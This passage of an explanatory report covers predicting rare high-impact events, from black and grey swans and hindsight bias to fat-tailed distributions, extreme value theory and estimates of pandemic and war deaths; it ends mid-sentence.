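# Predicting rare high-impact events and preparing for unforeseen technological change

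## What counts as a rare high-impact event

A rare high-impact event happens seldom, or has never happened before, and its effects outweigh those of the ordinary events around it. The usual examples are pandemics, world wars, stock market crashes and a few inventions. Insurers, central banks, epidemiologists and military planners have all tried to predict such events, mostly with their own methods and terms. Much of the general discussion now uses terms from *The Black Swan*, a bestseller by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes on probability.

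*Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) calls an event a black swan if it meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, it has an extreme effect, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. The effect may be good or bad, and Taleb's examples include both the spread of the internet and the events of 1914. The name refers to Europeans' assumption that all swans were white, which every swan they saw seemed to confirm until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697.

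A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event of a kind people know about in advance, without knowing when it will happen or how large it will be. The *Glossary* of the same book gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples. People can allow for such events to some extent but cannot work out their precise odds.

### Surprise depends on the observer

The same event can surprise one party and not another. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each feeding adds to the evidence that humans care about its welfare, so a turkey that kept statistics would be most confident of this on the evening of day 1,000. The slaughter comes on day 1,001. Nawalkha, in *Fooled by the Black Swan*, a critique of Taleb's investment advice, quotes the rest of the example, in which the slaughter is not a black swan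 for the butcher because he expects it. The butcher can predict it without any record of the feedings because he knows their purpose, which the turkey could not learn from any number of feedings.

*Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Barth and Schreft, 2025), defines black swans without reference to a particular observer. It reserves the term for events outside all human experience at the time, which force people to rebuild their models of cause and effect. After a grey swan, people keep the model and adjust its numbers. The distinction is meant to be practical, since a regulator who thinks of black swans as very unlikely events will spend money on better forecasts, which are no help against something nobody has conceived. Taleb had already rejected this approach. A footnote to a later printing of his prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, calls the search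 for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers make with the idea. The observer-dependent definition is more useful to anyone who has to prepare, because an event can catch them unprepared even when someone else knew it was coming, and the definition prompts them to ask what others know.

### Why past surprises look foreseeable

Mueller and Stewart (2016) make a different complaint about the third condition in *The curse of the Black Swan*. They point out that people, especially historians, explain virtually every event after the fact, so such explanations hardly distinguish black swans from other events.

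Psychologists call the underlying tendency hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they think that outcome was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment in 1975, in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which was obscure enough that few would know its result. The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving one of the endings as the true one, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the account.

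Readers who were not told how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate was about 21 per cent among readers not told the ending and about 38 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Only one of the four endings given to readers can have been true, so the increase did not come from reading the evidence better. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates were still inflated.

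Nobody would call the Gurkha war a black swan, so the experiment supports Mueller and Stewart's complaint. The third condition is a poor test for black swans, but it does give us reason to distrust the lists of missed warnings that appear after disasters. Records written before an event are better evidence of how foreseeable it was.

### From white to black

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, doubts that black swans form a category at all. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) discussed the black swans that the US National Intelligence Council had listed in *Global Trends 2030*, including pandemics, a collapse of the European Union, nuclear terrorism, cyberattacks and solar storms. He called these familiar worries "grayish". His own candidates for true black swans included a conclusive demonstration of parallel universes and the discovery of another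 advanced civilisation in the Milky Way. Older lists show the same pattern. In the 1960s, experts gathered by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer but missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and the internet.

Tetlock therefore proposed a continuum of greyness, which runs from white events, whose kind and frequency people understand well, to black events, which nobody has thought of. Tetlock has placed only one of the three cases below, COVID-19, on this continuum. This report places the other two based on what people knew beforehand.

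COVID-19 is the closest of these events to a white swan. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers place it closer to white than to black because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier and warning signals multiplied in late 2019. Its size also had a precedent in the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions. Yet Barth and Schreft class it as black, though they report that Taleb called it white. Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the event. Specialists expected a respiratory virus pandemic sooner or later, but far fewer people expected governments to shut down much of the world economy within weeks. Barth and Schreft also classify past events partly by what followed them, such as emergency intervention, news coverage and new legislation, which are signs of a large response but weak evidence of what anyone expected.

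The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 belongs in the middle because investors knew about crashes but not about one-day falls of that size. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 23 per cent that day, against about 13 per cent on the worst day of 1929, the standard example of a crash. Taleb names the 1987 crash among his black swans, but a later passage of his book, which Nawalkha quotes, says that a crash is no black swan for anyone who knows that the market can fall as it did in 1987. The two statements are consistent because many investors did not know this in September 1987, but investors in 1988 did.

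Nawalkha argues that since 1987 traders have no longer relied on the assumption that extreme moves are vanishingly rare when they value contracts that pay out only if share prices fall very far. His example is a contract from November 2011, when the S&P 500, another index of American shares, stood at about 1,253. The contract would pay out only if the index was below 600 some thirteen months later. The standard formula, which makes that assumption, valued it at about five cents, but sellers were asking $14.

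The attacks of 11 September 2001 were close to a pure black swan, but not quite one. *On the Plumage of Birds* notes that they were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. Mueller and Stewart object that few people would have called such an attack impossible. Terrorists had hijacked an airliner in 1994, and many people believed they meant to hit the Eiffel Tower. Others had speculated about something similar for years. Fischhoff's result is a reason to discount the 1994 precedent somewhat, since it looks more telling now than it did in 2000. Hindsight is less likely to distort the fact that the authorities had not required locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. Taleb goes further and treats the surprise as part of the cause. If officials had thought the risk worth acting on, the doors would have been locked and this attack would have failed, although the attackers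 might have tried something else.

An event's impact also depends on how people respond to it. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. In proportion to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart observe that Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and that few long-run consequences followed. After the 2001 attacks, the American government chose to go to war, and those wars account for a large part of the attacks' impact.

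### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Placing an event on such a scale depends partly on how well anyone can measure its likelihood, and explaining this takes a few terms from statistics. Suppose a commuter records the length of every bus journey for a year. The average is the total number of minutes divided by the number of journeys. The probability distribution describes how likely each length is. Most journeys might take 25 to 35 minutes, and an occasional one an hour. Two routes can have the same average but very different distributions, which matters to someone with a train to catch. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If the bus broke down on 4 of 200 journeys, the base rate of breakdowns is 2 per cent.

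The commuter sees only individual journeys and has to infer the distribution from them. The rarer an event is, the less reliable its estimated base rate, because establishing that rate takes a longer record. Taleb roughly estimates that it takes 3,000 days of records to establish that something happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more for something that happens once in 5,000.

People still use the distinction that the American economist Frank Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. An insurer with fire records for 100,000 similar houses faces risk, while a firm about to sell something no one has sold before faces uncertainty. Barth and Schreft relate this distinction to white, grey and black swans. People know that a white swan is possible and can estimate its probability. They also know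 that a grey swan is possible, but they don't know its probability. A black swan is missing from their list of possible events. Barth and Schreft add that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty have a complete list.

Deep uncertainty is a broader idea from research on long-term planning. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Knight's uncertainty concerns only the probabilities. When a city is deciding on a reservoir, for example, its engineers may disagree about how a warmer climate will change the river, and its residents about how much farmland a secure water supply is worth. People facing deep uncertainty can often list a range of plausible futures but, according to *Managing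 deep uncertainty*, cannot rank them by likelihood. In the worst case, the list is also incomplete, and black swans come from the possibilities it omits.

### Four meanings of "prediction"

People who argue over whether anyone can predict rare high-impact events often mean different things by "predict". They may mean giving an event's date, giving its probability within a period, describing the statistical properties of its class, or identifying the weakness of whatever it would hit.

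Most people expect a prediction to give a date, but the dates of rare events usually can't be predicted. In some fields, a credible prediction of the date would even make itself wrong. If traders believed that the market would crash on Monday, they would sell on Friday, and prices would fall before the predicted date.

Estimating the probability of an event within a period requires less knowledge than predicting its date, and can still change a decision. If the chance of some disaster is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Someone building a hospital can use that figure without knowing the year in which a disaster will happen. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had moved his estimate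 of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent. Such estimates are often possible for grey swans, which have at least some base rate, but not for black swans, because nobody has thought to ask how likely they are.

The statistical properties of a class of events include how often they occur, how quickly they become rarer as they get larger, and whether the largest can outweigh all the others combined. Seismologists know that earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, even though they cannot say when the next great earthquake will strike California. Similar reasoning applies, more loosely, to events that no one can name. In the discussion at Tetlock's class, the writer Stewart Brand remarked that so many things seem impossible that some of them are bound to happen this century.

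It can be possible to see that a company is fragile without knowing what will make it fail. The introduction to *The Fourth Quadrant* reprints a passage from 2006 in which Taleb wrote that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored American mortgage company, seemed to be sitting on a barrel of dynamite. He gave neither a trigger nor a date. The US government took control of the company in September 2008. One warning, remembered because it came true, is weak evidence of skill, but such warnings can rest on simple arithmetic. A firm that has borrowed $97 million to buy assets worth $100 million becomes insolvent if their value falls by more than 3 per cent, whatever the cause. If it had borrowed $50 million, the assets could lose almost half their value and the firm could still pay its debts.

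## Domains where one event can outweigh all the others

If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, both must be very tall, and the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each, as Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. One person usually accounts for most of an extreme total wealth, whereas an extreme total height requires two unusually tall people.

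In an unbounded domain such as wealth, one event can outweigh all the others together, while in a bounded domain such as height, no single event can noticeably change the total or the average. Taleb calls the unbounded domains Extremistan and the bounded ones Mediocristan. Statisticians call them fat-tailed and thin-tailed, where the tail is the part of a probability distribution that describes the most extreme outcomes.

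An average is a good summary only in a domain where values are bounded. The average height of American men, about 180 centimetres, is useful because even the most extreme heights are within a factor of two of it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contrasts this with the average population of an American city, town or village, which was 8,226 in the 2000 census. That figure is of little use because a large share of the population lives in cities hundreds or thousands of times larger.

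A quantity can be "bounded" in the sense used here without having a maximum. The normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height fairly well, has no maximum, but its tail falls so fast that enormous values hardly matter. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average. The chance of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations is about 1 in 740, and the chance of exceeding it by more than six is about 1 in a billion. Two three-deviation events in a row are about 1,800 times as likely as a single six-deviation event, so a very large total almost always comes from several moderately unusual values. Deaths in war, by contrast, cannot exceed the world's population, but one war can still kill more people than hundreds of others combined.

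### The tail exponent

The survival function, P(X > x), gives the exceedance probability for every size x, that is, the probability that an event is larger than x. In many unbounded domains it approximately follows a power law once x is large:

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the exceedance probability by 2^α, whatever the starting size. In one of Taleb's examples, 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million, and 1 in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling divides the proportion by four, so α is 2. In a normal distribution, going from three standard deviations to six divides the probability by more than a million, and the next doubling divides it by far more.

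The formula also shows why single events dominate. The chance of exceeding x twice in a row is P(X > x)², while the chance of exceeding 2x once is P(X > x) divided by 2^α. Once P(X > x) is smaller than 1/2^α, the single larger event is more likely, and the ratio between the two chances grows with x.

The tail exponent α also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Divide the possible sizes into bands of 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Events in each band are about twice as large as those in the band before, and 2^α times as rare. If α is 2, each band adds half as much to the mean as the one before, and the sum is finite. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and because the bands never end, the sum is infinite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the general condition that the average of X^p, where X is the size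 of an event, is finite only if α is greater than p. A finite mean therefore requires α above 1, and a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation) requires α above 2.

Any finite record has an average, but if the underlying distribution has no mean, that average never settles as the record grows, because eventually another event is large enough to push it up again.

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law, with P(X > x) = x^(−α) for every x above a minimum size of 1. We can use it to calculate the share of the total that comes from the largest events.

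1. The size that only a fraction p of events exceed is p^(−1/α).
2. The mean of all events is α/(α − 1), and the mean of those above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold.
3. The top fraction p therefore contributes p · p^(−1/α) · α/(α − 1) to the mean.
4. Dividing by the overall mean leaves p^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail exponent α | Share of the largest 1% | Share of the largest 20% | Does the variance exist? |
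|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 86% | No |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | No |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | No |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | No |
| 3 | 4.6% | 34% | Yes |

The row for 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20 rule", named after the observation that 20 per cent of Italians owned 80 per cent of the land. By comparison, if men's heights average 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest 1 per cent account for about 1.1 per cent of the total height.

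Step 2 also implies that large events have no typical size. If α is 2, events larger than 5 million average 10 million, and events larger than 500 million average a billion. Human lifespans differ because the expected number of remaining years shrinks with age. Taleb notes that a woman in a rich country can expect to live about ten more years at 79, but fewer than five at 90.

### Why past averages mislead

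People usually estimate a mean by averaging past observations. They rely on the law of large numbers, under which the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean, if one exists. The law does not specify how quickly this happens.

For a normal distribution, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, n, so halving it takes four times as much data. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks much more slowly. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses stable distributions, which sums of these heavy-tailed variables approach. For these distributions, the error is proportional to 1/n^(1 − 1/α). At α = 9/8 the exponent is only 1/9, so halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much data.

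Taleb and colleagues put α for the 80/20 rule at about 1.13, slightly below the value in the table. At that α, they report, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to gain as much reliability as 30 observations give for a normal distribution. At one observation a day, that would take about 270 billion years. The number needed falls steeply as α rises, to about 1.9 million at α = 1.25 and 737 at α = 1.5, according to a table in Taleb's book.

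The figure of 10¹⁴ is rough. The main text of the same book gives 10¹¹, and the 2018 paper gives more than a billion. The result depends heavily on how the two distributions are made comparable. If a single observation has the same average absolute error in both, the scaling rule above gives about 4.4 million observations for a stable distribution with α = 9/8, which is still far more than any record of wars, crashes or pandemics contains.

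The average from a short record also tends to be too low. Under the 80/20 rule, more than nine observations in ten fall below the true mean, so a short record will probably lack the large events that most affect it. Average losses then look low until a huge loss occurs. In Taleb's plot of twenty years of daily changes in a portfolio exposed to British interest rates, close to 99 per cent of the total variation came on one day, when the European Monetary System collapsed.

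One extreme event can therefore tell people more about a domain than many calm years. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, at least two partners called its loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. The chance of exceeding that is about 1 in 10²³ in a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 in a bell-shaped distribution with a power-law tail and α = 2. Taleb considers someone who was 99.9999 per cent sure that the normal distribution was right and saw the power law as the only alternative. He calculates that, after the loss, this person should put the chance that the normal distribution was right at about 2 in 10¹⁵. The loss rules out the normal distribution more decisively than any run of quiet days could rule out the power law. It does not prove that the power law is correct, since other distributions could also produce such a loss.

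### Adding and multiplying

One way to judge a domain before an extreme event occurs is to look at how its events come about. Height is the sum of many small influences, such as individual genes and childhood meals. The central limit theorem says that the sum of many independent contributions approaches a normal distribution if none of them dominates. Fortunes can violate this condition because one can exceed all the others combined, so adding them up does not produce a bounded domain.

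In other processes, effects multiply. One infected person infects several others, who infect several more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some epidemiologists compared the risk of dying from the disease with that of drowning in a swimming pool. Taleb objects that one person's infection makes others more likely to fall ill, while a drowning doesn't make anyone else more likely to drown. Even if the two risks were equal for one person on a given day, the national death tolls could be very different.

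Multiplication can turn an ordinary spread of growth rates into a power law. Suppose that many companies start at size 1 and that each grows at its own constant rate r, so that after t years its size is e^(rt). Suppose also that the growth rates follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, which means that the share of companies growing faster than r is e^(−λr). The average growth rate is then 1/λ. A company is larger than x if r is greater than (ln x)/t, so

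P(size > x) = e^(−λ(ln x)/t) = x^(−λ/t)

This is a power law with α = λ/t. If the average growth rate is 5 per cent a year, λ is 20. After ten years α is 2, and the largest 1 per cent of companies account for 10 per cent of the total size. After eighteen years α is about 1.1, and their share is 63 per cent. After twenty years α is 1 and the mean no longer exists. The growth rates stay the same and belong to a bounded domain, so the companies' sizes move into an unbounded one only because time passes.

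Taleb and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why epidemic forecasts go badly wrong. A small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a huge error in the number of deaths. When they drew a million growth rates, r, from an exponential distribution and calculated e^r for each, one value dominated all the others.

Some multiplicative processes do not produce a power law. If the growth rates follow a normal distribution, the sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) describes another case, which starts with a normal distribution whose estimated standard deviation may be too high or too low by a proportion ε. The estimate of that error may itself be wrong by the same proportion, and so on through n layers. The variance grows to (1 + ε²)ⁿ times its original value and the tails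 come to resemble a power law, but the mean stays finite. Real growth also stops at some point, because an epidemic runs out of people to infect and a company runs out of customers. Multiplying effects are therefore a good reason to suspect an unbounded domain, but they are not enough to determine the tail exponent.

### War deaths and the limit of world population

War deaths do not seem to be an unbounded domain, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.63, which would mean an infinite mean. The mean cannot be infinite, because the maximum was 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015.

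Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity, fit the power law there, and then convert back. If Y is the number of deaths, L the smallest number counted and H the world's population, the stretched value is

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The new scale barely changes death tolls of ordinary size. The estimate of 73 million deaths in the Second World War becomes about 73.4 million. A war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would become 5 billion, and one that killed 99 per cent would become 33 billion. The worst conflict in the data killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive, so every recorded war falls in the range where the two scales nearly agree, and the data look just as they would if there were no maximum.

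After the conversion back, the mean for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, adjusted to the 2015 population, is about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the recorded average of 18 million. Raising the assumed maximum from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean only to about 40 million. The estimate depends on wars larger than any that have happened, so it is less certain than it may appear from these figures. Even so, the method shows that a distant upper limit on deaths guarantees a finite mean without preventing one war from outweighing hundreds of others.

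A simple check for this dominance is to divide the largest event so far by the sum of all events so far, and to repeat this as the record grows. If the mean is finite, the ratio eventually falls towards zero. The ratio did not clearly fall towards zero in Cirillo and Taleb's population-adjusted data, even though the data cover two thousand years of wars.

### Distributions that look like power laws

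A power law forms a straight line when sizes and the probabilities of exceeding them are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and for a long time researchers took a roughly straight line as evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues showed that this evidence is weak. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight, even though exponential distributions belong to the bounded domain.

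They proposed a stricter procedure. Researchers first estimate the exponent and the size above which the power law holds. They then generate many artificial data sets from that power law and measure how far each differs from its own best-fitting power law. If no more than a tenth of the artificial sets fit at least as badly as the real data, they reject the power law. Finally, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating how probable the observed data are under each.

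Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets claimed to follow a power law and found that only some were consistent with one. (Their exponents are one higher than the tail exponents used here, because they describe the probability of each size, not of exceeding it. Their typical range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to tail exponents of 1 to 2.) Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few observations, and few disaster records have many more than 300. With about 100 observations or fewer, the test did not reject a power law for samples from any of the three distributions they tried. For data grouped into ranges, *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) reports that lognormal samples pass as power laws up to about 300 observations.

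Failing such a test does not show that a domain is bounded. The lognormal distribution is the clearest example, because its behaviour depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The largest 1 per cent of events make up about 2 per cent of the total when σ is 0.25 and about 37 per cent when σ is 2, as much as in a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.27. Taleb concludes that the long dispute over whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto has little practical importance.

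That is reasonable for judging whether a few events dominate, but not for estimating the probability of an event far larger than any on record. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can fit the same data equally well and still give enormously different frequencies for major earthquakes or meteor impacts. For example, a power law can be matched to a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 so that the two have the same level and slope at the size that one event in a hundred exceeds. The power law then gives about 12 times the lognormal's probability for events at least 100 times that size, and about 270 times for events at least 1,000 times that size.

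The data may show that a domain is unbounded without showing which curve describes it. When the data show neither, Taleb recommends treating the domain as unbounded. This is a rule for making decisions under ignorance, not a finding about the domain. Following it can take a lot of resources, because people must guard against extremes that may not exist. That is easier to justify where a mistake could be fatal.

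### The fourth quadrant

How much an unbounded domain matters to someone depends on their payoff, which is what they stand to gain or lose from each outcome. Some payoffs depend only on whether an event happens, while others also depend on its size. Taleb combines this distinction with the two kinds of domain to get four quadrants, which the examples below illustrate.

| | Bounded domain | Unbounded domain |
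|---|---|---|
| **Payoff depends only on whether the event happens** | First quadrant: a $10 bet that the next passer-by is over 1.9 metres tall | Second quadrant: a $10 bet that share prices fall by more than 10% tomorrow |
| **Payoff depends on the event's size** | Third quadrant: designing a lift for the total weight of twenty passengers | Fourth quadrant: insuring a city against floods with no limit on the payment |

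Statistical methods work well in the bounded domain. In the second quadrant, which covers yes-or-no forecasts, the probability may be hard to estimate, but no one can lose more than the stake. The usefulness of these forecasts for extreme events is disputed. In the fourth quadrant, the rarest events are the hardest to estimate, and misjudging them does the most harm.

A small error in α can change the expected loss from extreme events much more than their probability. Suppose an insurer's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million. If α is 1.5, one loss in 1,000 exceeds $100 million. If α is 1.1, about six in 1,000 do. But the amount these losses contribute to the expected loss per event rises 23-fold, from $0.3 million to $6.9 million. When Taleb estimated α from some 40,000 samples of economic data, the average error was more than 1.

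People can predict the average correctly and still be ruined. Taleb describes a firm that bet on calm markets in 2017 and went bankrupt although markets were as calm as it had predicted. In his simplified version, a contract pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move. He compares two weeks with the same average move, 0.71. In the first, the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the firm gains 2. In the second, they are 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, and the firm loses 18.

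Taleb advises working on the exposure instead of the forecast. In his notation, x is the event and F(x) is its effect on a particular person or organisation. An insurer cannot change the size of a flood (x), but it can limit how much of the damage it pays for (F(x)). Taleb calls this "clipping tails", and it moves the exposure from the fourth quadrant to the third.

Suppose the insurer above limits its payment to $100 million per event. Without the limit, its average payment would be $3 million if α were 1.5, $11 million if α were 1.1, and infinite if α were 0.9. With the limit, the averages would be $2.8 million, $4.7 million and $6.8 million. The insurer still does not know α, but it can now set a price and hold enough money to cover the worst case. An investor can similarly limit losses by buying a contract that pays out in a crash, or by borrowing less.

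The flood still does as much damage as before, but the city's residents or the government now bear any damage above $100 million. The limit has therefore moved the insurer out of the fourth quadrant but left them in it. Society as a whole cannot pass its losses on to anyone else, so it can leave the fourth quadrant only by limiting the damage itself, for example by not building on the flood plain.

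## Estimating events larger than any on record

Anyone deciding how high to build a dyke, or which parts of a flood plain to leave empty, needs to know how often the water will rise higher than any flood on record. A hundred years of records will probably contain no flood of the size that comes once in 1,000 years, so counting past floods isn't enough. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the probability of such events from the largest ones on record. Hydrologists, insurers and epidemiologists use it, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

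### The threshold method

The most common version of the method has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold, u, that only unusually large events exceed.
2. Subtract u from each event above it. The remainders are the excesses. Ignore the sizes of all smaller events.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses.
4. Multiply the fitted curve by p, the yearly chance of passing the threshold, and read off the probability of sizes beyond the record.

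The result is

P(X > x) = p · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how large the excesses typically are. The shape, ξ (the Greek letter xi), describes how slowly the tail falls and equals 1/α, where α is the tail exponent. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes p · e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential curve that belongs to the bounded domain. If ξ is negative, sizes have a maximum.

The generalised Pareto distribution suits extreme floods, epidemics and insurance claims alike because of a theorem that Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved in the 1970s. For a large class of distributions, whatever their overall form, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The theorem is roughly the counterpart for extremes of the central limit theorem for sums.

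Extreme value theory does not specify how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary events, which may follow a different curve, while a high one leaves too few events to fit. Statisticians often plot the average excess against the threshold and look for the point beyond which the plot becomes a straight line, as it should for a generalized Pareto distribution. They also refit the curve at several thresholds. If the approximation holds, the shape parameter ξ should stay about the same as the threshold rises. If ξ keeps drifting, the approximation may not hold.

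The Hill estimator is a quicker way to estimate ξ when the tail follows a power law. It averages the logarithms of the k largest events and subtracts the logarithm of the smallest. If the four largest losses are 800, 400, 200 and 100, the estimate is about 1.04. If the largest had been 1,600, it would be 1.21. Analysts repeat the calculation for many values of k and look for a range of k where the estimate is steady.

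Suppose u is 10, σ is 5, and the yearly chance of passing the threshold is 5 per cent. The table shows the sizes the formula gives for rarer events.

| Yearly chance of a larger event | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 71 | 255 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 224 | 2,505 |

A century of data would hardly be enough to tell the three columns apart, since they differ little in the first row. In this example, even 200 years of records would contain only about ten events above the threshold. The standard error of ξ, the typical size of the error in its estimate, is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n excesses. With ten excesses and a true ξ of 0.5, that is about 0.47. An estimate too low by that much would put the 1-in-1,000-year event at about 30, and one too high by the same amount would put it at about 235.

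### Dutch sea levels

In 1953 a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. At Hook of Holland the sea rose to about 3.85 metres above the national reference level. A government committee then proposed that the dykes protecting the most populous stretch of coast should withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached in any year, although usable surge records covered less than a century. Its statisticians estimated that level at about 5 metres by extending an exponential curve, which amounts to assuming that the shape parameter ξ is 0.

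With an exponential tail, each tenfold fall in probability adds the same amount to the flood height, so even a very cautious standard required dykes only about a metre higher than the 1953 flood. Dutch engineers still use extreme value theory to set the heights of dams and dykes. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, cite this work as a model for pandemic planning because it deals with the highest sea levels rather than the average. However, pandemics have a much heavier tail than sea levels do.

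### Pandemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. As in their study of wars, they transformed the death tolls to remove the limit set by the world's population. Twenty-five epidemics exceeded their threshold of 200,000 deaths. The fitted scale parameter was about 1.17 million deaths and ξ was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so α was about 0.62. After converting the results back to actual deaths, they estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

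The worst epidemic in the data, the Black Death, killed about 137.5 million people. The fitted curve implies that an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people has about a 0.4 per cent chance of killing more than a billion. With the same scale, that chance would be about 0.07 per cent if ξ were one standard error lower and about 1 per cent if it were one standard error higher.

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 per cent in each of 10,000 trials, and ξ never fell below 1. The test addresses moderate errors in the data, but not the possibility that they fitted the wrong kind of curve. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics well. Artificial data drawn from it reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law.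 Corral also found that α rose with the threshold instead of settling, as expected if the data were lognormal. A power law fitted as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, so Corral's result removes the evidence that mean deaths per epidemic are infinite, but it does not put a bound on the size of pandemics. In his fit, the logarithm of deaths has a standard deviation of 3.58, so the largest 1 per cent of epidemics would account for almost nine-tenths of all deaths.

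Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, instead divided each epidemic's deaths by its duration and by the world's population at the time, because the death rate per year determines how well hospitals cope. Their record has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have a known death toll. They left out later epidemics and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to study how diseases spread without these interventions. They estimated ξ at 1.40, well within the margin of error of the estimate from the 72 epidemics. The two records overlap, so the estimates are not fully independent, but their agreement makes it hard to argue that pandemics have a light tail.

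### War deaths and the "long peace"

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over history. Part of his evidence is the "long peace", the period since 1945 in which the great powers have not fought one another directly. If the decline is real, a curve fitted to two thousand years of wars exaggerates the present danger.

Cirillo and Taleb reject the statistical case for a decline. Their tail exponent of about 0.63 for war deaths corresponds to a ξ of about 1.6. Before adjustment for population, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began an average of 93 years apart, and the gaps varied by more than that average. Seventy years without one is therefore weak evidence of change. They also found that large conflicts since 1500, a period with better records, were consistent with a constant rate.

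Pinker divides war deaths by the number of people alive at the time, which is a reasonable measure of one person's risk of dying in a war. Critics reply that this makes early wars look enormous and can make war appear to decline even if wars themselves have not changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) adds that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent.

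Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, counting only deaths in battle. For the 51 wars with more than 7,061 deaths, α was 0.53, which corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9. The fit leads to a rough estimate of the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle:
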